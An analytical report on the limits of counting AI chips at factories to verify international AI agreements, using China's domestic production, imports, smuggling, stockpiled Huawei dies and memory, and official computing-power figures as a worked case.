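# Limits of chip production monitoring for verifying AI computing power and its use

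## How AI chip production would be monitored, and why

Chip production monitoring is a proposed way to verify international agreements that limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Inspectors would count AI chips at the factories that make them. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations that AI requires. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and, from China, Huawei's Ascend 910C. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of these chips working together, so the number of chips a country can access limits what its developers can train.

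No agreement to monitor AI chip production exists. Researchers outside government have drafted several, and most include some check at the factory. Counting chips there would show how much computing power a country adds through its own production, but not how many chips it had before inspections began, how many it imports, smuggles in or rents abroad, how many still work, or how they are used. China is the most useful example because it makes its own AI chips and also obtains foreign ones, both legally and illegally.

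### From wafer to training run

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware. TSMC's fabrication plants, or fabs, print circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer yields a batch of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

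A logic die can't do much modern AI work by itself because it needs a very fast supply of data, which comes from stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. TSMC then joins the die and the memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes TSMC's version, CoWoS, which places the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

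After testing, manufacturers mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into servers. The servers go to a data centre, where fast network links let thousands of chips work on a single training run, the computation that produces or improves a model. (Running a finished model is inference, and the same chips can usually do both.) The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

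FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × share of the peak actually reached × seconds

Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit rate would take about a week to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP and about two years for one of 10^24 FLOP.

An inspector at a packaging plant would see mainly AI chips, and would see them nearly finished, whereas a leading-edge fab mostly makes other things. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest. The same four companies used nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025 and roughly 80–85% of CoWoS packaging capacity. However, inspecting only known packaging plants could miss logic dies that a fab sends to an undeclared one.

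Counting at several points in production would let inspectors check the tallies against each other. Each chip design uses a fixed number of dies and memory stacks, so the tallies from the fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant should agree once inspectors allow for parts that fail testing. A shortfall at one stage would point to diversion, the redirection of chips or parts from a declared buyer or place to an undeclared one.

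### What the proposals would have inspectors do

The most detailed text is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes or might be making AI chips, from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic dies through testing, packaging and assembly. The body would then track each new chip until it reaches a declared facility. Any plant where such tracking proves impossible would have to stop making AI chips.

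The draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Coalition members could generally sell one another chips, with the technical body tracking each sale. Equipment sales would need the agreement of the coalition's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The drafters reason that a chip is useful for a few years, while a plant can make new ones for many, and that a country might join, build up its plants and then withdraw. The Council could also cap annual production for the same reason. If monitoring proved unworkable, Scher and colleagues would consider a ban on all new AI chips, though the plants would still need some monitoring to confirm that they make only other kinds of chip.

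Article VI sets out what to monitor but leaves the methods to an annex that is still to be written. The drafters cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants, weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them. They concede that chips are harder to monitor, since a chip's outside reveals little about what it can do. Elsewhere in their notes, they write that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and specialised matrix circuits. Both points can be right, but together they imply that weighing vehicles at the gate would not be enough and that inspectors would have to be inside the plant, with access to designs or test results.

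In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors could use a plant's floor area, or its number of lithography machines, to put a ceiling on how many chips it can make. Inspectors could also take sample chips partway through production to check that they carry any security features an agreement requires. The ceiling wouldn't rely on the plant's own records, but it would probably be loose. If AI chips take about a ninth of leading-edge wafers, a ceiling based on all wafers would be about nine times the real AI output, and inspectors would need records of what the plant made to narrow the gap. A simpler way to evade inspection, which Wasil and colleagues list, is to run a plant without declaring it.

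*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, mainly adds record-keeping. Firms at key points of the supply chain would register their production facilities with a central verifier and keep a chain of custody, a documented trail of every transfer and period of storage for the components. Inspections, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits would test whether a plant has its declared capacity and whether it makes or ships anything undeclared. Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on defeating these checks.

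All three works propose counting chip production alongside other measures. The draft treaty has separate articles on existing chips and on chip use. Its drafters write that monitoring only new chips would be insufficient because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Wasil and colleagues list fab inspection as one of ten methods, alongside inspections of data centres and AI developers. Scher and Thiergart combine fab inspection with data-centre inspections and checks on what the chips are running.

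Not every proposal pairs the two, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, including these three. According to its tables, seven include production tracking or fab inspections, and all eight include some control on how known chips operate. But two that track production, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, include no measure for finding hidden chips. An agreement based on either would depend on countries honestly declaring the chips they already own.

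### Why start at the factory

The main reason to monitor AI chips at the factory is that few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could manage that many sites. Millions of AI chips already exist, however, and as far as Scher and Thiergart know, no authority has ever tracked them centrally. Monitoring data centres would be harder because there are tens of thousands of them, most contain no AI chips, and it is hard to tell from outside which ones do.

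The same concentration makes the supply chain difficult to copy in secret. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced logic chips at around 90%, and they think only two or three plants support the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. A country that wanted an unmonitored production line would need its own substitutes for TSMC's process, the HBM and much of the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the plants would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

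The argument that chip production can be monitored because it has few suppliers is strong for the world as a whole but weaker for China. US export controls pushed Huawei onto a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI attributes roughly 6% of the AI chips of 2025 to Huawei, but these are most of what a production monitor in China would need to count. Tracking ASML's EUV machines would reveal little about Huawei's production, since export controls keep those machines out of China. Article VI's drafters acknowledge China's emerging supply chain as a caveat and still consider monitoring quite feasible. They may be right, but the feasibility would then come from China's consent to inspectors in its own plants rather than from the shortage of suppliers elsewhere.

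### Adding up unlike chips

The stock is all the computing power that exists at a given date, and the flow is what is added over a period. The baseline is the declared or estimated stock on the day monitoring begins. A chip counts toward the stock even if it has not been plugged in, which matters because most available data record sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) warns that a chip may not be used until some time after it is sold.

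Simple chip counts would be misleading, since a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. The usual unit is therefore the H100-equivalent (H100e), a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an Nvidia H100, which is about 1,980 trillion. Here "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and lower precision allows more operations per second. No official 8-bit figure exists for Huawei's 910C, so You and colleagues assume twice the 16-bit rate, or about 1,500 to 1,600 trillion, which makes one 910C equal to roughly 0.8 H100e. The older 910B equals about 0.3 to 0.4 H100e. They convert Huawei's estimated 2025 production of some 800,000 chips into about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000.

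The draft treaty instead defines the unit in terms of 16-bit operations. The two definitions give the same result for chips whose speed doubles when the precision halves, such as the H100, but different results for other chips, so an agreement would have to choose one.

A bigger problem is that H100e measures arithmetic speed but ignores memory. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market and reduced its arithmetic speed to satisfy US export rules. Nvidia's specifications give it about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.15 H100e. But the H20 has more memory than the original H100 (96 gigabytes versus 80) and reads it faster. When a model generates text, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. For that work, an H20 can keep up with an H100. For training a large model from scratch, where arithmetic is usually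 the bottleneck, 0.15 is a much more accurate comparison.

H100e totals also leave out interconnect (the links between chips) and software, both of which affect how chips perform in practice. Chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so a group with slow interconnect does less computing than its H100e total suggests. The week-long run on 16 H100s described above assumed half of peak speed, which the treaty's drafters call optimistic. A chip with immature software may run much slower than that, with the same H100e rating.

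Scher and colleagues accept that memory is important but hold that it matters less than operations per second. That simplification is reasonable for a treaty aimed at large training runs, but poor for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that measure, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e remains the most practical common unit, and nearly all the estimates of national computing power use it or a similar unit.

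### The accounting

A country's stock follows from simple addition and subtraction, with every term in H100e and every term after the baseline running from the day monitoring begins:

**stock now = baseline + domestic production + imports − exports − losses**

Imports include smuggled chips. Losses are chips that have failed or that their owners have scrapped. Developers can also use chips that stand in another country over a network, an arrangement known as remote access, so the computing power at a country's disposal differs from the stock on its soil:

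**usable computing power = stock now + computing power rented abroad − computing power rented out**

Production monitoring measures only domestic production, which is one of several quantities that determine how much computing power a country can use. Suppose a hypothetical country had a baseline of 1,000,000 H100e when monitoring began. Since then it has made 500,000, imported 300,000, exported none and lost 100,000, leaving a stock of 1,700,000. It also rents 200,000 abroad and rents out none, so it can use 1,900,000 in total. Inspectors who counted every chip made in its factories would report 500,000, about a quarter of that total. If the baseline estimate were off by 30%, the error would be 300,000 H100e, or three-fifths of the production they counted.

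A production count is much better suited to tracking the world's total computing power than to establishing what one country has. Globally, imports cancel exports, and computing power rented from abroad cancels computing power rented out, so only the baseline, production and losses remain. In China's case, inspectors in every plant that makes Huawei's chips could replace the estimated range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e a year with a nearly exact figure, but China's baseline, imports, exports, rentals and losses would remain as uncertain as before.

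Every term in both lines is also a quantity of hardware, so the sum doesn't show how the hardware is used. A cluster of 100,000 H100e adds the same amount whether its operators spend the year translating documents or doing a prohibited training run.

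## What a count of new chips does establish

The strongest argument for counting chips at the factory is that it doesn't require agreement on how many chips a country already has. Inspectors could hold the country to an annual production limit while negotiators were still arguing about its existing stock.

A count by inspectors at the packaging plants would also replace some weak estimates, and it would not depend on chip prices or outside analysts. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Nvidia is the best-documented company, because Epoch AI can divide the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter by estimated chip prices and then check the result against public statements. Even so, Epoch AI's model estimated 2.54 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation through October 2025, while a statement by Nvidia's chief executive implied 3 million. For Huawei,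 Epoch AI has no revenue model and combines outside analysts' estimates.

### The errors a perfect count leaves

The count does much less for the total stock, because errors in the other terms remain. If the errors are independent of one another, their variances add:

**var(stock) = var(baseline) + var(production) + var(imports) + var(exports) + var(losses)**

A perfect count of new chips eliminates the uncertainty about production but leaves the other four sources of uncertainty unchanged. The uncertainty about the total stock is then at least as large as the largest of those four.

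Errors in the baseline and in imports may not be independent, and some cancel out. If an analyst wrongly dates a smuggled chip's arrival to after monitoring began, the baseline is one chip too low and imports are one too high, so the total is correct. But an unnoticed chip is missing from the total regardless of when it arrived, and this mistake is probably more common.

### How fast the uncounted share shrinks

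The best reply to the baseline problem is that old chips soon become a small part of the whole. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months. (Growth was nearer sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge led by Nvidia's new H100.) If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year and continued to do so, the total ever sold would grow 2.5-fold a year too. Chips older than the start date would then make up 1/2.5, or 40%, of all the computing power ever sold after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. For any yearly growth factor g, the rule after t years is:

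**share older than the start date = 1 / g^t**

Sales haven't always grown at that rate, but a rough check with real figures gives a similar result. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100e for the leading chip designers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million in 2026. Those shipments would reduce the older chips to at most 47% of the total within a year, even before counting other companies' new chips. If Nvidia accounts for 60% of the new computing power, roughly its recent share of the total, the older chips' share would fall to 34%.

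The result is fairly sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may be temporary, until sales of Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, appear in its accounts. If growth were twofold each year, the older chips' share would be 50% after one year and still 12.5% after three.

If production stops, the share of chips that predate the count doesn't shrink. Under the ban on new AI chips that Scher and colleagues keep as a fallback, inspectors could confirm that factories were making none, but every AI chip in the world would predate the count. A factory count is therefore less informative under a halt than while production continues. The halt would at least keep the number of uncounted chips from growing, but a verifier would have to rely entirely on other sources to learn about the existing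 stock.

Dilution also shrinks only the relative error. If the 20 million H100e were a baseline and wrong by 30%, the error would be 6 million H100e on the first day and still 6 million three years later (ignoring chips that fail), though it would have fallen from 30% of the total to about 2%. A 2% error is tolerable if the parties care about the balance of computing power between them, but not if they want to prevent any training run above 10^24 FLOP, as the draft treaty does. A hidden cluster of 18,000 H100e, running at half its peak 8-bit rate, could finish a run of that size in about 16 hours, however many monitored chips there were elsewhere.

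### Slower dilution in China

The 2.5-fold growth is a world figure, and most of it comes from chips made for American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, partly from stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could reach around 1 million H100e a year by 2028. That is close to a constant flow, and under a constant flow the old share falls much more slowly:

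**share older than the start date = baseline / (baseline + yearly production × years)**

ChinaTalk's figures imply that about 1.8 million H100e were in China when it made its estimate. The table starts from that baseline and adds 1 million H100e a year from Huawei, excluding imports, losses and other Chinese makers.

| Years after monitoring begins | World, sales growing 2.5-fold a year | China, constant 1 million H100e a year | Production frozen |
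|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 47% | 100% |
| 3 | 6% | 38% | 100% |

At that pace, China would need about 26 years to reach the 6% that the world reaches in three, and the old chips would have stopped working long before then.

Huawei's output could also grow much faster. Epoch AI considers an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, in which 2 million memory wafers are started each month by the end of 2030 and 30% of them go to HBM. It calculates that Huawei would make roughly 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at least six times the 1.8 million baseline. A factory count would then cover most of China's computing power within months, and any limit would be hard to verify without one. Epoch AI also considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could give it in 2028. Huawei would make about 11 million H100e in that case,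 but Epoch AI calls it implausible, at a cost of over $40 billion.

Both scenarios depend on memory because HBM, more than logic dies, currently limits how many chips Huawei can make. That partly restores the argument from concentration, which is otherwise weak for China. Only two Chinese firms, CXMT and the smaller XMC, are beginning to make HBM in quantity, so inspectors who counted their output would have an independent upper limit on the number of chips that use it. But half the units Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, about 750,000 chips of a model called the 950PR, probably don't use HBM. Huawei appears to have designed them to use a slower, more plentiful type of memory, similar to that in phones. Counting HBM stacks would miss these chips, so inspectors would also have to count finished chips.

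### A test on China's computing power

ChinaTalk tried to count all the AI chips available to China, by any route, and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
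| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Even if inspectors had monitored every Chinese plant since it made its first AI chip, they would have counted only about a third of the total, or half of what was physically in China. Such an early start is the most favorable assumption for monitoring. If monitoring had begun in January 2026, nearly all of those 904,000 H100e would have been part of the baseline.

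They would also have had to look at many companies other than Huawei, whose chips account for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e. The rest came from nine other companies, the largest being Alibaba's chip unit at 70,500. ChinaTalk leaves out some smaller firms because it could find no specifications for their chips.

A perfect count would barely narrow the overall range. Adding the low ends of ChinaTalk's four estimates, and then the high ends, gives very nearly its overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If the domestic figure were exactly 904,000, the same method would give 2.1 to 4.6 million, which is about 18% narrower. This method assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a rough calculation that adds their variances gives about 2.2 to 4.0 million before the count and 2.3 to 4.0 million after it, which is only 7% narrower. Most of the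 uncertainty comes from smuggling and renting, for which ChinaTalk had to rely on simulations. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also gives a wide range for smuggling, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through 2025, and the difference between those figures is larger than Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

Counting chips would remove only part of the domestic error. ChinaTalk attributes the width of that range mainly to converting Chinese chips, especially Huawei's, into H100e, and only partly to the number of chips.

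The estimate of 2.8 million has some support from a companion article by Nick Corvino, which worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models need and reached nearly the same total. But ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, a much weaker claim than its 90% range. It also did not subtract chips that have burned out. The one-third share, however, is less uncertain than the total. If domestic production were at its high end and the other three parts at their central estimates, the share would be 36%.

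The domestic share may be rising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, by rated speed, after official exports of the H20 stopped. If foreign supply stayed shut off, a count of chips in Chinese factories would cover more of the computing power China acquires each year. But Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200 to China by April 2026, so the domestic share depends heavily on US trade policy.

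### Why estimates of China's share differ

ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e sold by the leading designers. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lower share using customs records and data on domestic production. It put about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's earlier estimate by owner was lower still, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

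Most of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. The estimate by owner covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but leaves out chips that were smuggled or are rented abroad. ChinaTalk's legal imports and Huawei's chips alone add up to 1.16 million H100e, or about 6% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's figure. Adding the other Chinese makers and the smuggled chips raises the total to 1.8 million, or 9%, which is near the customs-based share. The rented chips account for the rest. The match with the customs figure may be partly luck, since the two estimates cover different periods and the world total grew quickly in between.

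Customs records can also disagree about the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. An estimate of national shares based on Malaysia's records would put several billion dollars' worth of servers in the wrong country.

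A rented chip can reasonably count for more than one country. If a Chinese company rents a cluster in Malaysia from an American cloud firm, the chips have an American owner, a Malaysian location and a Chinese user. ChinaTalk points out that American customers could presumably rent some of the same machines, so national shares of accessible computing power can add up to more than 100%.

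## Chips and parts that existed before the count began

An annual production limit can work without a baseline, but a cap on a country's total computing power needs one, as does an agreement to destroy or shut down a share of its existing chips. The baseline would have to include finished chips and any logic dies and memory the country has in storage, since a packaging plant can turn those stored parts into chips after monitoring begins.

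### Chips that China bought legally

The chips China bought legally from Nvidia and AMD are the best-documented part of its baseline. The table breaks down ChinaTalk's total of about 460,000 H100e by model.

| Chip | When China bought it | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | Same period | 3,000 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
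| Nvidia H800 | Same period | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI308X | Same period | 32,500 | 21,523 |

Nvidia changed the models it sold in response to US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the chips as the A800 and H800. A year later the United States restricted those too, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic. The H20 makes up three-quarters of the units in the table but slightly less than half of the total H100e.

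These figures are more certain than the rest of ChinaTalk's count because Epoch AI could calculate most of them from the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report. For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025, which is roughly 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's average price of about $11,400. It also helps that Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 specifically for China. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so ChinaTalk had to estimate how many went to China, and that estimate accounts for most of the uncertainty in its legal total.

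Even these estimates are not very precise. For the first quarter of 2023, Epoch AI gives a central figure of 29,250 A800s and a range of 22,439 to 38,054. According to Tom's Hardware, the market-research firm IDC reports that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards to China and AMD shipped 160,000, in a period when Huawei shipped 812,000. The Nvidia figure exceeds ChinaTalk's count for all the years since 2020. IDC may be including smaller cards that ChinaTalk and Epoch AI leave out. If so, a baseline would first require agreement on which chip models to count.

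Chinese chipmakers' filings can help too. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025, including cheap ones for small devices. Epoch AI used revenue from the cheap chips to estimate their number at about 7,200, leaving about 110,000 AI chips for data centres. Cambricon also reported making 127,673 chips that year, about 10,000 more than it sold, and a baseline built only from sales would miss such unsold chips.

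Negotiators could get a more accurate count than they would by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia presumably knows how many H20s it shipped, and the US government could require it to hand over the records. Those records would make the count of legal imports nearly exact, but they wouldn't show where the chips are now or whether they still work.

### Dies and memory in storage

Huawei's stored parts are the clearest example of existing stock that a count of finished chips would miss. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei used intermediaries to obtain more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, a Tom's Hardware article, gives a lower figure. It reports that government officials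 told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them.

Physical evidence supports part of this account. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples of the Ascend 910C. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it. If so, the TSMC dies in the 910Cs that Huawei finished in 2025 had left the fab the year before.

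Huawei stockpiled memory as well. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Samsung shipped 7 million of those between the US announcement of HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline at the end of that month.

Each 910C contains two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Huawei can therefore make one from stored parts without anyone printing a new wafer, and the number it can make depends on whichever part runs out first:

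**chips from storage = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)**

The packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. With 2.9 million dies, 13 million stacks and an 80% yield, the supply of dies limits output to 1.16 million chips, or around 900,000 H100e. That is about as much as ChinaTalk attributes to all AI chips made by Chinese companies so far. The two figures overlap because Huawei has already used many of these parts, but the calculation shows how much computing power a country can hold as unassembled parts.

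Inspectors who watched only the fabs would see none of it. Inspectors at packaging plants would see the chips being finished, but only at plants they knew about. The stored parts are easy to hide because they take up little space, use no electricity and give off no heat. Each die measures about 665 square millimetres, so 2.9 million of them laid edge to edge would cover roughly 1,900 square metres, and far less if stacked in trays. A monitor would therefore need a declared inventory of dies and HBM, and some way to check it against the records of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

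### How much of the stockpile is left

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year and the TSMC dies to last until about mid-2026. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei still had enough memory at the start of 2026 for 280,000 910Cs. The calculation starts from the same 13 million stacks and assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would supply 350,000 chips, of which 80% would work.

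The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, there would have been enough for only 150,000 chips. A packaging yield of 70% also gives 150,000. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably used some smuggled memory in 2025, which would have saved part of the stockpile and left enough for about 430,000 chips, but it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. At roughly 0.8 H100e per chip, 150,000 to 430,000 chips equal 120,000 to 340,000 H100e.

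Those amounts are large compared with Huawei's expected output of 880,000 H100e in 2026. In Epoch AI's central estimate, well over a third of that output comes from 910Cs built with old or smuggled memory. Monitoring that began in January 2026 and counted only newly made HBM would have missed all of those 910Cs.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of old memory to run out during 2026, and that memory has few other uses because it doesn't meet the specifications of Huawei's newer 950DT. But unused dies may be accumulating. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to produce enough dies in 2025 for about 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. They expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 Ascend chips of both kinds because it lacked HBM. If the surplus dies are in storage, Huawei could turn them into chips quickly whenever it obtained more memory. Inspectors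 would need to count the plentiful part (here, dies) as well as the scarce one (HBM), because the supply of the plentiful part determines how fast production could increase.

### What China has declared

The obvious way to start a baseline is to ask each country for its total AI computing power, and China already publishes a figure. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put this total at 1,590,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. (A PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, and 1,000 PFLOPS make an EFLOPS.) The figure is genuine, as CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a news report on the website of China's trade promotion council, attributes it to the annual report of the National Data Administration.

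This figure is hard to compare with the outside estimates because neither the comment nor the news report gives the precision of the operations. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the assumed precision changes the result by a factor of two. The table converts this figure and two others from vice-ministers at the industry ministry, one in Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) and one in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

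| Date | Official figure (EFLOPS) | H100e if 8-bit | H100e if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 398,000 | 797,000 |
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | 803,000 | 1,608,000 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 951,000 | 1,903,000 |

The 16-bit reading fits the outside estimates better. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100e of chips in China, or 1.4 million without the smuggled ones, and the December figure falls between the two if it is read as 16-bit. The 8-bit reading would mean the official total omits more than half of the chips ChinaTalk counts.

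However, the growth looks odd under the 16-bit reading. China would have added about 811,000 H100e in the second half of 2025, when it could no longer import H20s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made only about 530,000 H100e in the whole year. Data centres may have been installing chips they bought earlier, or the two government bodies may count differently.

Other Chinese figures suggest the counting method does vary. In early 2025, IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for the year, and the official result was 53% higher. A government plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a 2025 target of more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power, with 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. The official result is 15 times that AI target. A change of unit is a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap than the very rapid growth of China's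 AI industry.

Provincial figures offer another check on the national total. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 65.51 EFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of 2025, in a province with 284 data centres. The national total is 24 times that figure, but mainland China has only 31 provinces and equivalent regions. Either the computing power is spread unusually evenly among them, or the province and the central government are measuring different things.

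The official figure still has some use. China evidently collects data province by province, and CCPIT mentions a national platform that already monitors 1,129 computing facilities. A treaty declaration could draw on the same system, but it would have to list chips by model and number. Inspectors could then convert to H100e themselves.

### Working backwards from use

A baseline can also come from the demand side. Nick Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk went from China's use of AI to its number of chips in four steps:

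1. He estimated that serving finished models to users, from chatbots to surveillance systems, keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Chips in service are idle some of the time. Corvino assumed that they are busy 55% of the time, so the work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. He estimated that training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours per chip, which implies another 128,000 H100e.
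4. The total is about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumed that only 20% of China's chips are at work at any moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the answer by five. Corvino based the 20% on conversations and the range other people use. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

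The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. It divides 558,000 by 20%, the assumed share of all chips working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes an allowance for idle chips. The number working at a given moment is about 271,000, made up of 237,000 for serving models and a yearly average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half of the published figure.

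The estimates of use are also rough. Corvino put demand from Chinese businesses at 40% of the American level, based partly on his impression of how well various American companies are doing. For training, he started from the computing time the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and added 50%, because he believes Chinese developers understate how much they use.

According to Fujian Provincial Government (2026), officials put China's daily use at 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) at the end of 2025. Corvino's figures for large business customers imply that one H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens a day would require 5.2 million H100e, 22 times his estimate for all such work. His figures for casual chatbot users imply about 12.5 million tokens an hour, which would reduce the requirement to 333,000.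 Reliably estimating the size of China's stock from token counts would require much better data on which models produce the tokens and on which chips.

The agreement between Corvino's 2.8 million and ChinaTalk's supply-side total is therefore weak confirmation. The two authors worked separately and compared results only at the end, but both ranges are very wide, and another equally defensible utilisation rate would have moved Corvino's figure by a million or more. The two totals may also measure different things. The supply-side count includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, while Corvino describes his result as China's chip stock. His method does support a rough minimum. If his estimates of use are about right, China needs several hundred thousand H100e for the work it is already doing, so a declaration far below that would not be credible.

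### Whether governments could count more accurately

Governments have intelligence sources that outside analysts lack. Some optimistic AI safety researchers think US and Chinese agencies could each probably estimate the other country's chip count to within 5%, which would be enough for a basic agreement. They argue that neither country is likely to start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records will exist for most of them. Each government could also help by proving to the other how many chips it has.

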